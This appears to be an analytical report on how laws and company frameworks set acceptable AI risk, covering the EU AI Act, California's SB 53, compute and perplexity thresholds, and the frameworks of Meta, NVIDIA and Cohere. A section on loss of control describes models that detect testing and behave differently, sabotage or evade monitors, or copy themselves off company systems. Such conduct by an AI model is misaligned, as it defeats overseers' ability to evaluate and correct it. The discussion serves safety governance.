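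On costs, the more lenient reading seems somewhat stronger, since Article 9 already contains a test of reasonableness. But the dispute is almost entirely about how much effort a firm must make, and neither reading limits how much harm may remain. A vendor might make every feasible change and still have a tool that discriminates too much to sell, or make only the cheap changes and be well within any sensible limit.

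Courts may end up deciding, case by case, which risks are acceptable. They will usually hear a case after somebody has suffered harm, when people tend to overestimate how predictable the harm was. To counter this, judges could borrow the "business judgement rule" from company law and ask whether the provider made its decision carefully, using what it knew at the time, rather than whether they would have accepted the same risk. This would be fairer to providers, but it would also turn the main outcome test in Article 9 into another process requirement.

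### Late standards and later deadlines

*Harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, were supposed to help providers make these judgements. A provider who follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. In July 2026 the EU therefore postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws.

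The earlier date covers employment, education and credit, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay should give companies access to standards and guidelines before the requirements take effect, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. So as of December 2026, the hiring vendor does not yet have to meet Articles 9 to 15, although ordinary discrimination law still applies to employers who use the tool.

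The vendor may be able to avoid the requirements for longer. Under the amended Act, a system already on the market when the requirements take effect may stay there, and the vendor may keep selling new copies, until its design changes significantly. All the requirements then apply. This rule spares firms from rebuilding every old product at once, but it could discourage a vendor from redesigning a biased tool.

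The standards, once published, will probably not set a limit on acceptable risk. The Commission asked for general methods that work for many kinds of system, and a limit that suited hiring software would not suit a medical device. A provider could follow every standard and still have to defend its own limit.

Bans can require judgement too. The July 2026 amendment prohibits AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban is simple to apply to a system made for that purpose. Applying it to a general image generator requires judging whether such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and whether the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The EU suggests measures such as filtering images and detecting abuse, and expects them to match the state of the art, but it doesn't give a permissible failure rate.

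### The European code for frontier models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", roughly the potential for very large-scale harm. Developers can choose to sign the *Code of Practice* (2025) and use it to show that they meet these duties. The Code comes from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

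A signatory begins by writing a safety and security framework. It then identifies the systemic risks of its model, develops scenarios for how each could lead to harm, tests the model and estimates the risk. Under the Code's fourth commitment, the signatory sets its own criteria for accepting systemic risk and uses them to decide whether to go on developing, selling or using the model. It must send the AI Office a report on the model before the model goes on the market, keep the report up to date and report serious incidents.

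The Code fixes the steps and the paperwork, but the signatory decides, within limits, which risks are acceptable. The detailed measures call for a margin of safety and for measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The AI Office also sees the framework and may object to it. Even so, two companies could follow the same steps and accept quite different risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this structure closely, with a "systemic risk acceptance determination" and tiers for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A company can also revise its framework. Three new versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies, so outsiders can see what changed.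 Frequent revision makes sense while models are improving quickly, but it also lets a company loosen the limits it set for itself.

The Code has a more definite rule for cybersecurity. A signatory doesn't have to meet the cybersecurity commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing a model when a better one is free. This is a test of *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds to what people could already do without it. The rule is fairly easy to apply, although its strictness depends on what other developers publish.

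Under the Code's own text, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the law. The European Union confirmed in the 2026 amendment that codes of practice, unlike harmonised standards, give no presumption of conformity.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it applies, how it protects the model from theft and how it uses outside assessors. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, and they normally have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. They may not make materially false statements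 about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These figures set how severe a harm must be for the law to cover it, but they don't limit how likely it may be. One developer might release a model only if it estimated the chance of such an incident at below one in a million a year, while another might accept one in a thousand. Both could write frameworks that complied with the law.

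New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has adopted a similar approach. In all three states, developers must disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, but they choose their own capability thresholds, safeguards and acceptable level of risk.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this division of labour in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They share Schuett and colleagues' worry that acting too early could entrench bad policies, but add that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and in return requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check and future lawmakers can use.

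The Carnegie report presents California's SB 53 as a first step towards stronger policy. It advises the state to improve how it evaluates models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and successive models may become much more capable very quickly. Officials still have to decide which companies SB 53 covers, how detailed the published frameworks should be and which incident reports need attention first.

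The level of detail in the frameworks may matter most. Others can check whether a company kept a promise to delay any model that passes a particular test, but it is hard to imagine what would break a promise of only "appropriate safeguards". Developers must follow what they publish, which gives them a reason to be vague. California can correct this only if it insists on detail and has people who can judge what developers write.

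A company can comply with such laws and still be far from safe. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template that companies could adapt into their own frameworks, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels", and that the template might not fully comply with the rules either. METR evidently thought that a company could need such a document for legal purposes even if it was inadequate as a safety plan.

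### Counting computation

Laws about frontier AI have to identify the models they cover, preferably before anyone has released them. Lawmakers have mostly relied on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. For a typical language model, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

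The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model in this example falls below that threshold, but training it on twice as much text would put it over, at 1.2 × 10²⁵. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Compute is a convenient proxy because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and an inspector can compare the estimate with hardware records. But it is crude. As training methods improve, developers can get the same capabilities from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses models that would once have crossed it. Compute also does not reflect who will use a model or what safeguards surround it. A policy proposal from Anthropic would combine computing power with computing cost, test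 performance, revenue and research spending to decide which companies to regulate.

These weaknesses are tolerable when crossing a compute threshold only triggers further work. The developer of a harmless model that crosses it does some unnecessary testing. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, but regulators can add other triggers, and the EU can designate models below its compute threshold. A compute limit on what companies may build would be much harder to justify, because it could block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one.

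### Limiting how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a proxy that measures the model itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports the plan that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman put forward on 30 November. Leading developers would agree on limits to how far AI could exceed human ability and revise them over time. To go past a limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the wider aim as "pacing the frontier", which would combine collective action by the companies with government intervention.

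The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which captures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. To calculate its perplexity, researchers take the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, multiply them together, take the reciprocal and then take the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of tokens:

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

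Suppose a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better prediction lowers perplexity, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

An advantage of perplexity over compute is that it reflects improvements from more efficient training methods even when the number of operations stays the same. It is also continuous, so a developer can watch a model approach a limit during training. A pass-or-fail test of whether a model can help with a particular attack gives less warning.

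Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

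A model can become better at writing software or running a long project through practice, without becoming much better at predicting ordinary text. A developer near the perplexity limit would therefore have a reason to train its model more through practice and less on prediction. It might even make its model worse at predicting the text used in the test while keeping the skills that matter. Perplexity also varies with the text and with how a model divides words into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both before comparing scores.

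Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but his objections are strong. Volkswagen had to break the law to keep its high emissions out of the official test, whereas an AI company could legally pass a perplexity limit by changing its training methods. Perplexity might still be useful as one warning sign among several, but it cannot replace judgement about safety, because Altman and Brockman's plan also depends on deciding which safeguards are good enough.

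### Proposals for firmer rules

Some critics think developers have too much discretion. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups urged the US Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. In November, the US policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) called for a common scale of hazard levels, with compulsory safeguards for each level.

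The US Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and biological laboratories have official biosafety levels. The US standards agency NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together write a scale for AI modelled on these. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months, with a plan for putting it into practice. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models, to check that the safeguards matched the level.

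Such a scale would leave much less to developers' judgement, because a company could no longer decide that a model at a high hazard level needed only light protection. But somebody would still have to define the levels and assign each model to one, which is much harder for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors can measure how much radioactive material a nuclear facility holds, which largely determines its category, but there is no comparable measure of a model's tendency to escape control.

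The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a different proposal, finds no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement or loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. It also warns that if Congress overrides state laws before these methods exist, the state rules will disappear while the federal system still can't function.

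This is a serious problem for the hazard scale, particularly with a six-month deadline. Europe's standards were still late almost two years after the AI Act entered into force. But the American scale would cover far fewer kinds of harm, and the agencies could begin with rough levels and improve them. For example, they could require strong protection against theft for any model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon in expert tests, even while experts disagree about how to measure loss of control.

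Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) combines testing with legal limits. Governments would have to test the most advanced models before release. Microsoft also wants AI systems that conduct AI research on their own to face stricter safeguards and limits as they become more autonomous and capable. AI-assisted research directed by people could continue. For other dangerous capabilities, legislators would give governments powers in advance, starting with demanding information or more testing and extending, if necessary, to restricting computing power.

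Microsoft is less definite about what should be illegal. It calls for "an important, evidence-based conversation" about putting the most dangerous capabilities off-limits, and its summary gives no threshold at which autonomous research would have to stop. Still, setting the powers in advance would let a government that discovered a dangerous capability act without first passing a new law. Microsoft wants governments to build on standards that industry is already developing, while keeping authority over the requirements. That would save time, but it would also give companies considerable influence over the tests they have to pass.

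Several bills in Congress would make some of this compulsory. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. None would override stronger state laws, which avoids the gap the institute feared.

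The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to remove judgement through legislation. The July 2026 text from Rep. Trahan's office, *The Frontier Act* (2026), uses the same thresholds as California, 50 casualties and $1 billion. According to the office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers to assess whether they had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This would move the judgement from the developer to someone more independent, but the verifier would still have to interpret the undefined word "acceptable", as a European provider must under Article 9. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the control of AI risks, beginning with the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks".

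## Naming the harms and rating the use before safeguards

AI companies define harms in two main ways. Some start from a disaster and work back to the abilities a model would need to cause it, as Meta does for its most advanced models. Others start from a use and work forward to what could go wrong, as NVIDIA mostly does. Both companies want to estimate inherent risk, which is the risk before counting safeguards, but they arrive at noticeably different lists of harms.

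### Working back from a catastrophe

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) begins with a list of catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent. For each outcome, Meta's experts, sometimes with outside specialists, write threat scenarios describing how an AI model could help cause it. They then work out which *enabling capabilities* a model would need, and choose or design evaluations to test for them. Meta usually runs these evaluations on a version of the model without safeguards, to get an upper limit on the risk before mitigation.

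One of the outcomes Meta names is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from long-running scams. In the threat scenario, AI chooses victims, writes to them, wins their trust and moves their money, at a much lower cost than criminals could manage without frontier AI. Capabilities that would enable this include running tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts, and passing money through chains of accounts without triggering anti-money-laundering controls. To choose its evaluations, Meta asks experts what currently limits scam operations, then tests whether a model could remove those limits.

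The scenarios also specify who the attackers are. For biological and chemical weapons, Meta distinguishes small groups with little training from well-resourced experts. A model that explains technical material simply could greatly help untrained attackers, while experts, who already understand the material, might gain more from a model that can operate specialised design software. A single test of biological knowledge would not measure this difference.

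Any link in the chain can be wrong. A low test score rules out a scenario only if criminals need the ability being tested. If a few hundred very persuasive accounts could make them as much money as tens of thousands, a model that fails the test for running tens of thousands might still make scams far more damaging. Meta acknowledges that it cannot anticipate every scenario.

Most developers start in the middle of this chain, with capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, reports that most of them describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) contrasts this with traditional safety engineering, which begins with hazards and hazardous events, and notes that it is still unclear which hazardous events to identify for frontier AI. Capabilities are easier to test than outcomes but harder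 to interpret, since a model that is good at chemistry could help a student, a drug company or a poisoner. In the first version of its framework, Meta (2025) argued that starting from outcomes avoids treating a model as dangerous just because it has a particular capability. Meta also expects a list of outcomes to last longer than a list of capabilities.

Meta has already changed its outcomes, though. In 2025, its first cybersecurity outcome was an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. In 2026, it became a cheaper or easier attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The new wording is closer to outcome-based control because it describes a harm instead of a technical feat, but it is harder to apply. Evaluators can watch a model break into a test network, but they have to judge whether the same skill would cause a "significant" loss, and Meta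 does not give a figure for that.

For the research group SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Meta came fourth overall with only 21%, but had the highest score, 41%, for modelling how risks lead to harm. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete scenarios or causal pathways. All twelve companies scored 10% or less on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. Meta's scores are for the 2025 version of its framework, and all the scores measure written promises, which may differ from what the companies do.

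### Which harms get onto Meta's list

Meta includes an outcome only if it passes four tests. The biased hiring tool shows how much they exclude.

| Test | What Meta requires | The biased hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Experts can identify a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it | Passes easily |
| Catastrophic | The effects would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible | Fails for one employer, though less clearly if most large employers used the same tool |
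| Net new | Nobody could bring it about at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using existing tools, without general-purpose AI | Fails, because recruiters discriminated before AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People would feel the effects at once, or nobody could feasibly put them right | Mostly fails, because the employer can reopen the round |

Meta calls harms outside the list serious but leaves them to other processes. For example, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes tests of its Muse Spark model against long-standing policies on violence, child safety and crime. But the framework's chain from outcome to evaluation doesn't cover those harms, so it gives outsiders little help in judging how well Meta controls them.

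The 2025 version of the "net new" test compared an outcome with what people could do using existing tools and resources, and did not exclude AI. An attack could therefore drop off the list as soon as any company released a model that made it possible. The 2026 version prevents this by comparing the outcome with a world without general-purpose AI, but individual models can still be compared with their rivals. Meta defines an *uplift study* as an experiment that compares people who have the new model with a control group who have only existing resources, including existing AI models. An outcome can therefore stay on the list while each new model appears to add little to the risk, because its rivals are already nearly as capable.

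Read strictly, the last test includes a slow harm if nobody could undo it. That is hard to establish in advance because slow harms, like New Zealand's leaky homes, are often easy to correct early on and very hard to correct later. Meta's fraud outcome also fits this test awkwardly. Scammers take money from one victim at a time and banks sometimes refund it, so mass fraud does not seem much more sudden or permanent than some of the harms that Meta leaves out. Meta apparently uses the tests more as guides to judgement than as strict rules.

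Requiring a scenario that evaluators can simulate keeps the framework practical, but it can exclude a harm, however likely, because nobody knows how to test for it. Meta puts some of these harms on a separate list of "emerging" risks, including the risk that AI could direct swarms of drones to injure people and the risk that people could gradually lose the skill to supervise AI systems they have come to depend on. Nuclear weapons are on this list partly because Meta thinks attackers lack materials more than they lack expertise.

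Stelling and colleagues complained that the 2025 version gave tests for including a risk without explaining why the excluded risks failed them. The explanation about nuclear materials partly addresses this complaint, but harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind's framework covers, is on neither of Meta's lists.

### When the outcome is a failure of oversight

Meta added loss of control in 2026. It defines this as when people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could significantly affect the world, and have no feasible way to regain that power. It names two outcomes under this heading, losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor a model while it operates.

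Neither outcome is a harm in the ordinary sense, since a broken monitor doesn't hurt anyone by itself. Meta chose these outcomes because it doubts that anyone can foresee every way an uncontrolled AI system might cause a catastrophe, or when. Its research suggests that many of these ways involve the failure of the same few control mechanisms, so it watches those mechanisms. This is a reasonable response to Howell's objection that nobody can list every harm beforehand.

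Meta describes two ways a firm could lose the ability to evaluate its models. AI development might speed up so much that new capabilities appear faster than staff can test them. Or a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did, so that its test results no longer predict what it does in use. Monitoring could also fail in two ways. A model might sabotage the monitor by disabling or corrupting it, or evade it by learning to make its output look compliant. Meta treats sabotage and evasion separately because they need different safeguards and different skills, since only sabotage requires the model to interfere with computer systems.

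The approach is weakest in linking failed oversight to harm. Meta's plausibility test requires a causal path to the catastrophe, but for loss of control Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. Without a description of the harm, it is hard to say which failures matter most. Being unable to monitor a model that drafts advertisements seems much less dangerous than being unable to monitor one that runs a power grid, yet both would count as the same kind of failure.

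Control could also fail even if evaluation and monitoring both work. Monitors might raise an alarm that nobody has the knowledge or authority to act on, or a model might copy itself to computers outside the company. Meta includes loss of human oversight and loss of containment among its emerging risks, but says it needs more research before it can assess them rigorously. For now, Meta's nominally outcome-based rules on loss of control are closer to requirement-based control, because in effect they require the company to keep its testing and monitoring working. This approach is sensible when nobody can measure the harm itself.

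### Working forward from a use

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA gives each AI model a preliminary rating from 1 to 5 during the design phase. The company scores the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy separately, and the highest score becomes the rating. The table gives NVIDIA's examples, which are not exhaustive, and the paperwork and approval that each rating requires.

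| Rating | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Documents and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no particular industry | Object detection, recommendation, translation | Responds to requests through an interface | Engineers document test results |
| 2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Text generation, image or speech synthesis | Agent with predictable (deterministic) behaviour | Engineers document test results |
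| 3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Agent with less predictable behaviour | Engineers document safeguards and test results, with periodic review |
| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed risk assessment and approval by a business unit leader |
| 5 | No examples | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that acts without user approval | Detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee |

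A model that recognises objects is rated 1 if a shop uses it to count stock. The rating rises to 3 if a hospital uses it to recognise surgical instruments, because a mistake could injure a patient. If the shop lets the model act entirely on its own, the rating is 5. No use is rated 5 by itself, so even a military product can get the top rating only through its capabilities or autonomy.

Taking the highest score prevents low scores from offsetting a high one. If scores were averaged, a product with scores of 1, 1 and 5 would get 2.3 and would not go to the committee. But the rule doesn't account for risks that add up. A hospital system that scores 3 for its use and 1 on the other two measures gets the same rating as one that scores 3 on all three. The rule can also rate a product too high. An agent that reorders shampoo for a shop without asking anyone would get a 5, the same as a frontier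 model.

The hiring tool would probably get a low rating. It recommends applicants (1) and responds to requests from recruiters (1). NVIDIA's examples of uses don't include hiring, but they put education and finance at 2. If hiring were also rated 2, engineers would only have to document their test results. The AI Act, by contrast, treats hiring software as high-risk. NVIDIA could rate such products more strictly than its examples suggest. Sorting by industry is a problem because "finance" covers both summarising an annual report and refusing someone a mortgage.

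NVIDIA does not let ordinary safeguards lower the rating. The perception software in an automated vehicle keeps a rating of 3 even with perfect perception and backup systems. This rule makes sense because the rating determines how closely others examine a product. If a team could lower the rating by promising good safeguards, it might avoid the examination that would show whether the safeguards worked.

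A team can lower the rating by restricting the use. Testing the model under well-defined conditions and then technically preventing its use outside them could lower the rating from 5 to 4. Unlike adding a safeguard, this changes the use case. A general-purpose model that can answer questions only about one company's invoices has fewer ways to cause harm than the same model open to any request, and testers can cover a larger share of them. A filter that blocks harmful requests leaves the range of uses unchanged and only makes some kinds of misuse less likely.

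In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Limiting the types of input a model accepts might confine it to conditions the team has tested, but Simkin and colleagues also list such limits among the measures that make a hazard more predictable. A licence that forbids certain uses is not enough, because it doesn't prevent them by technical means. Restrictions are also hard to rely on when customers can download and modify a model, and NVIDIA distributes many of its models as files.

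Simkin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that NVIDIA was not developing any frontier models, which they defined as models that exceed the most advanced existing models. In March 2026, NVIDIA announced a coalition to develop open "frontier-level" models (NVIDIA, 2026), and its catalogue describes Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, as "frontier-scale" (NVIDIA, 2026). A model could fit either description without exceeding all its rivals, so it might not count as frontier under the 2025 definition. This should make little difference to the rating, because any model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities gets a 5.

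### Putting a number on each hazard

After the preliminary rating, NVIDIA assesses particular hazards in detail. Its teams can consult a collection of known hazards that the company built from incident databases, market data and other sources. For frontier models, where past incidents are a poor guide, NVIDIA also plans stress tests based on extreme but plausible scenarios. It lists four hazards they might present: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Meta includes loss of control, which NVIDIA does not, but leaves out manipulation and discrimination.

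NVIDIA scores each hazard with a formula:

risk = likelihood × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The first bracket represents severity. The second represents how hard the hazard is to notice and anticipate, so a high detectability score means the hazard is difficult to detect. Likelihood is scored as 1 (very low), 2 (low), 3 (medium) or 4 (high). Each of the other four factors takes one of three values.

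| Factor | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Transient | Intermittent | Permanent |
| Speed of onset | Gradual | Rapid | Instantaneous |
| Detectability | Easy to detect | Hard to detect | Latent |
| Predictability | Localised | Uniform | Random |

Suppose that people try to make a model produce disinformation. Before any controls, the likelihood is high (4), and the effects are permanent (2) and instantaneous (2). The fault is latent (2) but localised (0.5). The score is:

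4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 0.5) = 4 × 4 × 2.5 = 40

The developer then adds three controls. Blocking harmful prompts cuts the likelihood to low (2). Limiting how often each person can use the model makes the onset gradual (0.5). An invisible watermark makes the output easy to detect (0.5). The new score is:

2 × (2 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2 × 2.5 × 1 = 5

Simkin and colleagues give an example with the same three controls and the same residual score of 5, but with an initial score of 49, which their scale cannot produce. The highest possible score is 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, and the next highest is 4 × 4 × 3, or 48. The 49 may be a slip in a template, but it means readers cannot work out from the example how much each control is supposed to contribute.

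More seriously, the formula omits how many people are harmed and how badly. "Severity" means only how long the effects last and how fast they arrive, so a permanent, instantaneous harm gets the same severity score whether it kills a million people or deletes one person's photographs.

The likelihood scale makes this worse for rare catastrophes. It runs from 1 to 4, so the ratings for a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-two chance could differ by a factor of only four. A hazard with a very low likelihood can therefore never score more than 16 (1 × 4 × 4), even if it would kill millions. A shop's chatbot that often quotes an out-of-date price would also score 16 (4 × 2 × 2) if the likelihood were high (4) and the fault were intermittent, rapid, hard to detect and uniform (1 for each).

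Simkin and colleagues put little weight on the exact scores and consider it far more useful to compare risks across models. But in this example, the formula gets the comparison of risks wrong. NVIDIA has other protection against such mistakes, because any frontier model gets a 5 and goes to a committee whatever its hazards score. Stelling and colleagues call the scoring sophisticated but find no apparent connection to threat scenarios. With a scenario, the assessor would at least have to describe who would suffer and how badly.

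The formula is more useful for planning safeguards. Each control has to change a particular factor, so a team that adds a watermark must explain whether the watermark makes disinformation rarer or easier to spot. Engineers could add a factor for the number of people affected, with steps of ten, a thousand, a million and so on, without losing this benefit.

### One model in two settings

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, also starts from how its models are used, but it rates likelihood and severity in words. Its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* gives illustrative ratings for four harms in companies. Cohere says the same models would have "a different risk profile" in a consumer chatbot but does not rate the harms there. The last column below is therefore an inference from Cohere's reasons for its ratings.

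| Harm and use | Likelihood in a company | Severity | What a public chatbot would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination when a model summarises CVs for hiring managers | High | High | Probably less common, because most people aren't hiring |
| Insecure code written for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high | Severity would vary more, from a hobby website to a business that holds customers' data |
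| Stories involving child sexual abuse from a writing assistant | Low | Very high | More likely, without an employer's controls |
| Code for spreading malware | Low | High to very high | More likely, for the same reason |

Employees are unlikely to ask a model for malware on a work computer, because their employer may control what they do there and could dismiss them. An anonymous member of the public has less to lose. The model could write the same code in both settings, but the likelihood of harm differs, so a developer cannot rate a model once and apply the result in every setting.

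Cohere's low ratings depend on controls that its customers "typically" have, so they are not estimates of inherent risk. NVIDIA's rule would not allow such controls to lower a rating. If a customer lacks them, the likelihood could be much higher than the one in Cohere's table. Cohere may not be able to check, because some customers run its models on their own computers, which it cannot access.

Cohere's reason for rating discrimination as highly likely is also weak. It cites a large body of research on the subject, but the amount of research on a harm does not measure how often the harm happens. The rating itself seems sensible, given what happened with Amazon's hiring algorithm, and it gives discrimination much more weight than NVIDIA's sorting by industry probably would.

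### Likely harms before speculative ones

Cohere (2025) introduced its framework by saying that it was "not focused on speculative risks" and would concentrate on the practical problems that businesses and governments face. The framework lists radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication as examples of risks that other companies emphasise. Cohere argues that research on such risks often lacks clear threat models and mature methods. It criticises studies of AI and biological weapons for looking only at access to information, when an attacker would also have to complete many other steps. It also criticises them for not systematically comparing language models with the internet.

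This choice has some merit. A biased summary of a CV can keep somebody from getting a job today, and a company with limited staff may prevent more harm by fixing such bias than by studying a remote catastrophe. Cohere also knows more about its customers' work than about weapons. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere the highest score of the twelve companies for prioritising severe and probable risks, because it explains how it assesses both likelihood and severity.

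They also gave it the lowest score overall, 8%. Among other things, they criticized Cohere for excluding some risks as speculative without indicating what would change its mind. That omission is serious for irreversible harms, since the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. A risk that has been poorly researched is uncertain and may not be small. Cohere also considers a new model safe enough to launch when tests show no significant decline from earlier versions. Those tests concentrate on harms it can already measure, so this method could miss a danger that grows as models improve.

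Some of the evidence that Cohere wanted can be collected. Meta's uplift studies compare people who use a new model against people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, which is a stricter comparison than the one Cohere found missing. Besides access to information, Meta's threat scenarios consider who the attackers are and whether they could produce a weapon on a large scale.

The business setting is a stronger argument for Cohere's priorities, but it has limits. An employer's controls make staff less likely to misuse a model, but they do little against somebody who steals it or gains access by posing as a customer. Many of Cohere's users also start with its API before moving to more advanced arrangements. Cohere could keep discrimination and insecure code at the top of its list and still specify which test results would make it investigate risks from weapons or autonomous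 research.

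## Setting the acceptable band

To decide whether a use may go ahead, a firm needs more than the ratings that NVIDIA and Cohere use. It needs a level of residual risk above which it rejects the use, a lower level below which it accepts the use, and a rule for cases in between. British safety regulators have used bands of this kind for more than thirty years, mostly for hazards that are easier to measure than those of AI.

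### Britain's three zones

The British approach grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. HSE did so, noting that this use of "tolerable" was new, and later extended the approach to other hazards. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes three zones of risk, with suggested boundaries for the risk of death.

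| Zone | One person's risk of death per year | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Stop the activity or make it safer, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Assess the risk properly, reduce it as low as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically |
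| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, although employers still owe any reasonably practicable precaution |

The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers because the public has the risk imposed on it for the good of society, while workers earn a living from theirs. HSE set the lower boundary at one in a million because that is tiny compared with the ordinary risk of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime. The legal duty to take reasonable precautions still applies below this boundary.

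HSE calls these figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 14,600 workers in mining and quarrying died at work, and about 1 in 389,000 in services. Even mining was well below the upper limit, so the limit alone would not have required the industry to reduce its risks. Employers are pressed to improve mainly by the duty to keep reducing risks in the middle zone.

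The zones combine three ways of deciding how much safety is enough, each of which HSE considers inadequate alone. Regulators can give everyone a right to a certain level of protection, but fixed limits often lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. They can weigh costs against benefits, but then no risk is too high if the benefits are large enough. Or they can demand the best available controls, which would require furniture workshops to be as clean as medicine factories. In HSE's scheme, the right to protection sets the maximum risk, costs and benefits matter mostly below that limit, and good technical practice applies everywhere, so even an outcome limit comes with some fixed requirements.

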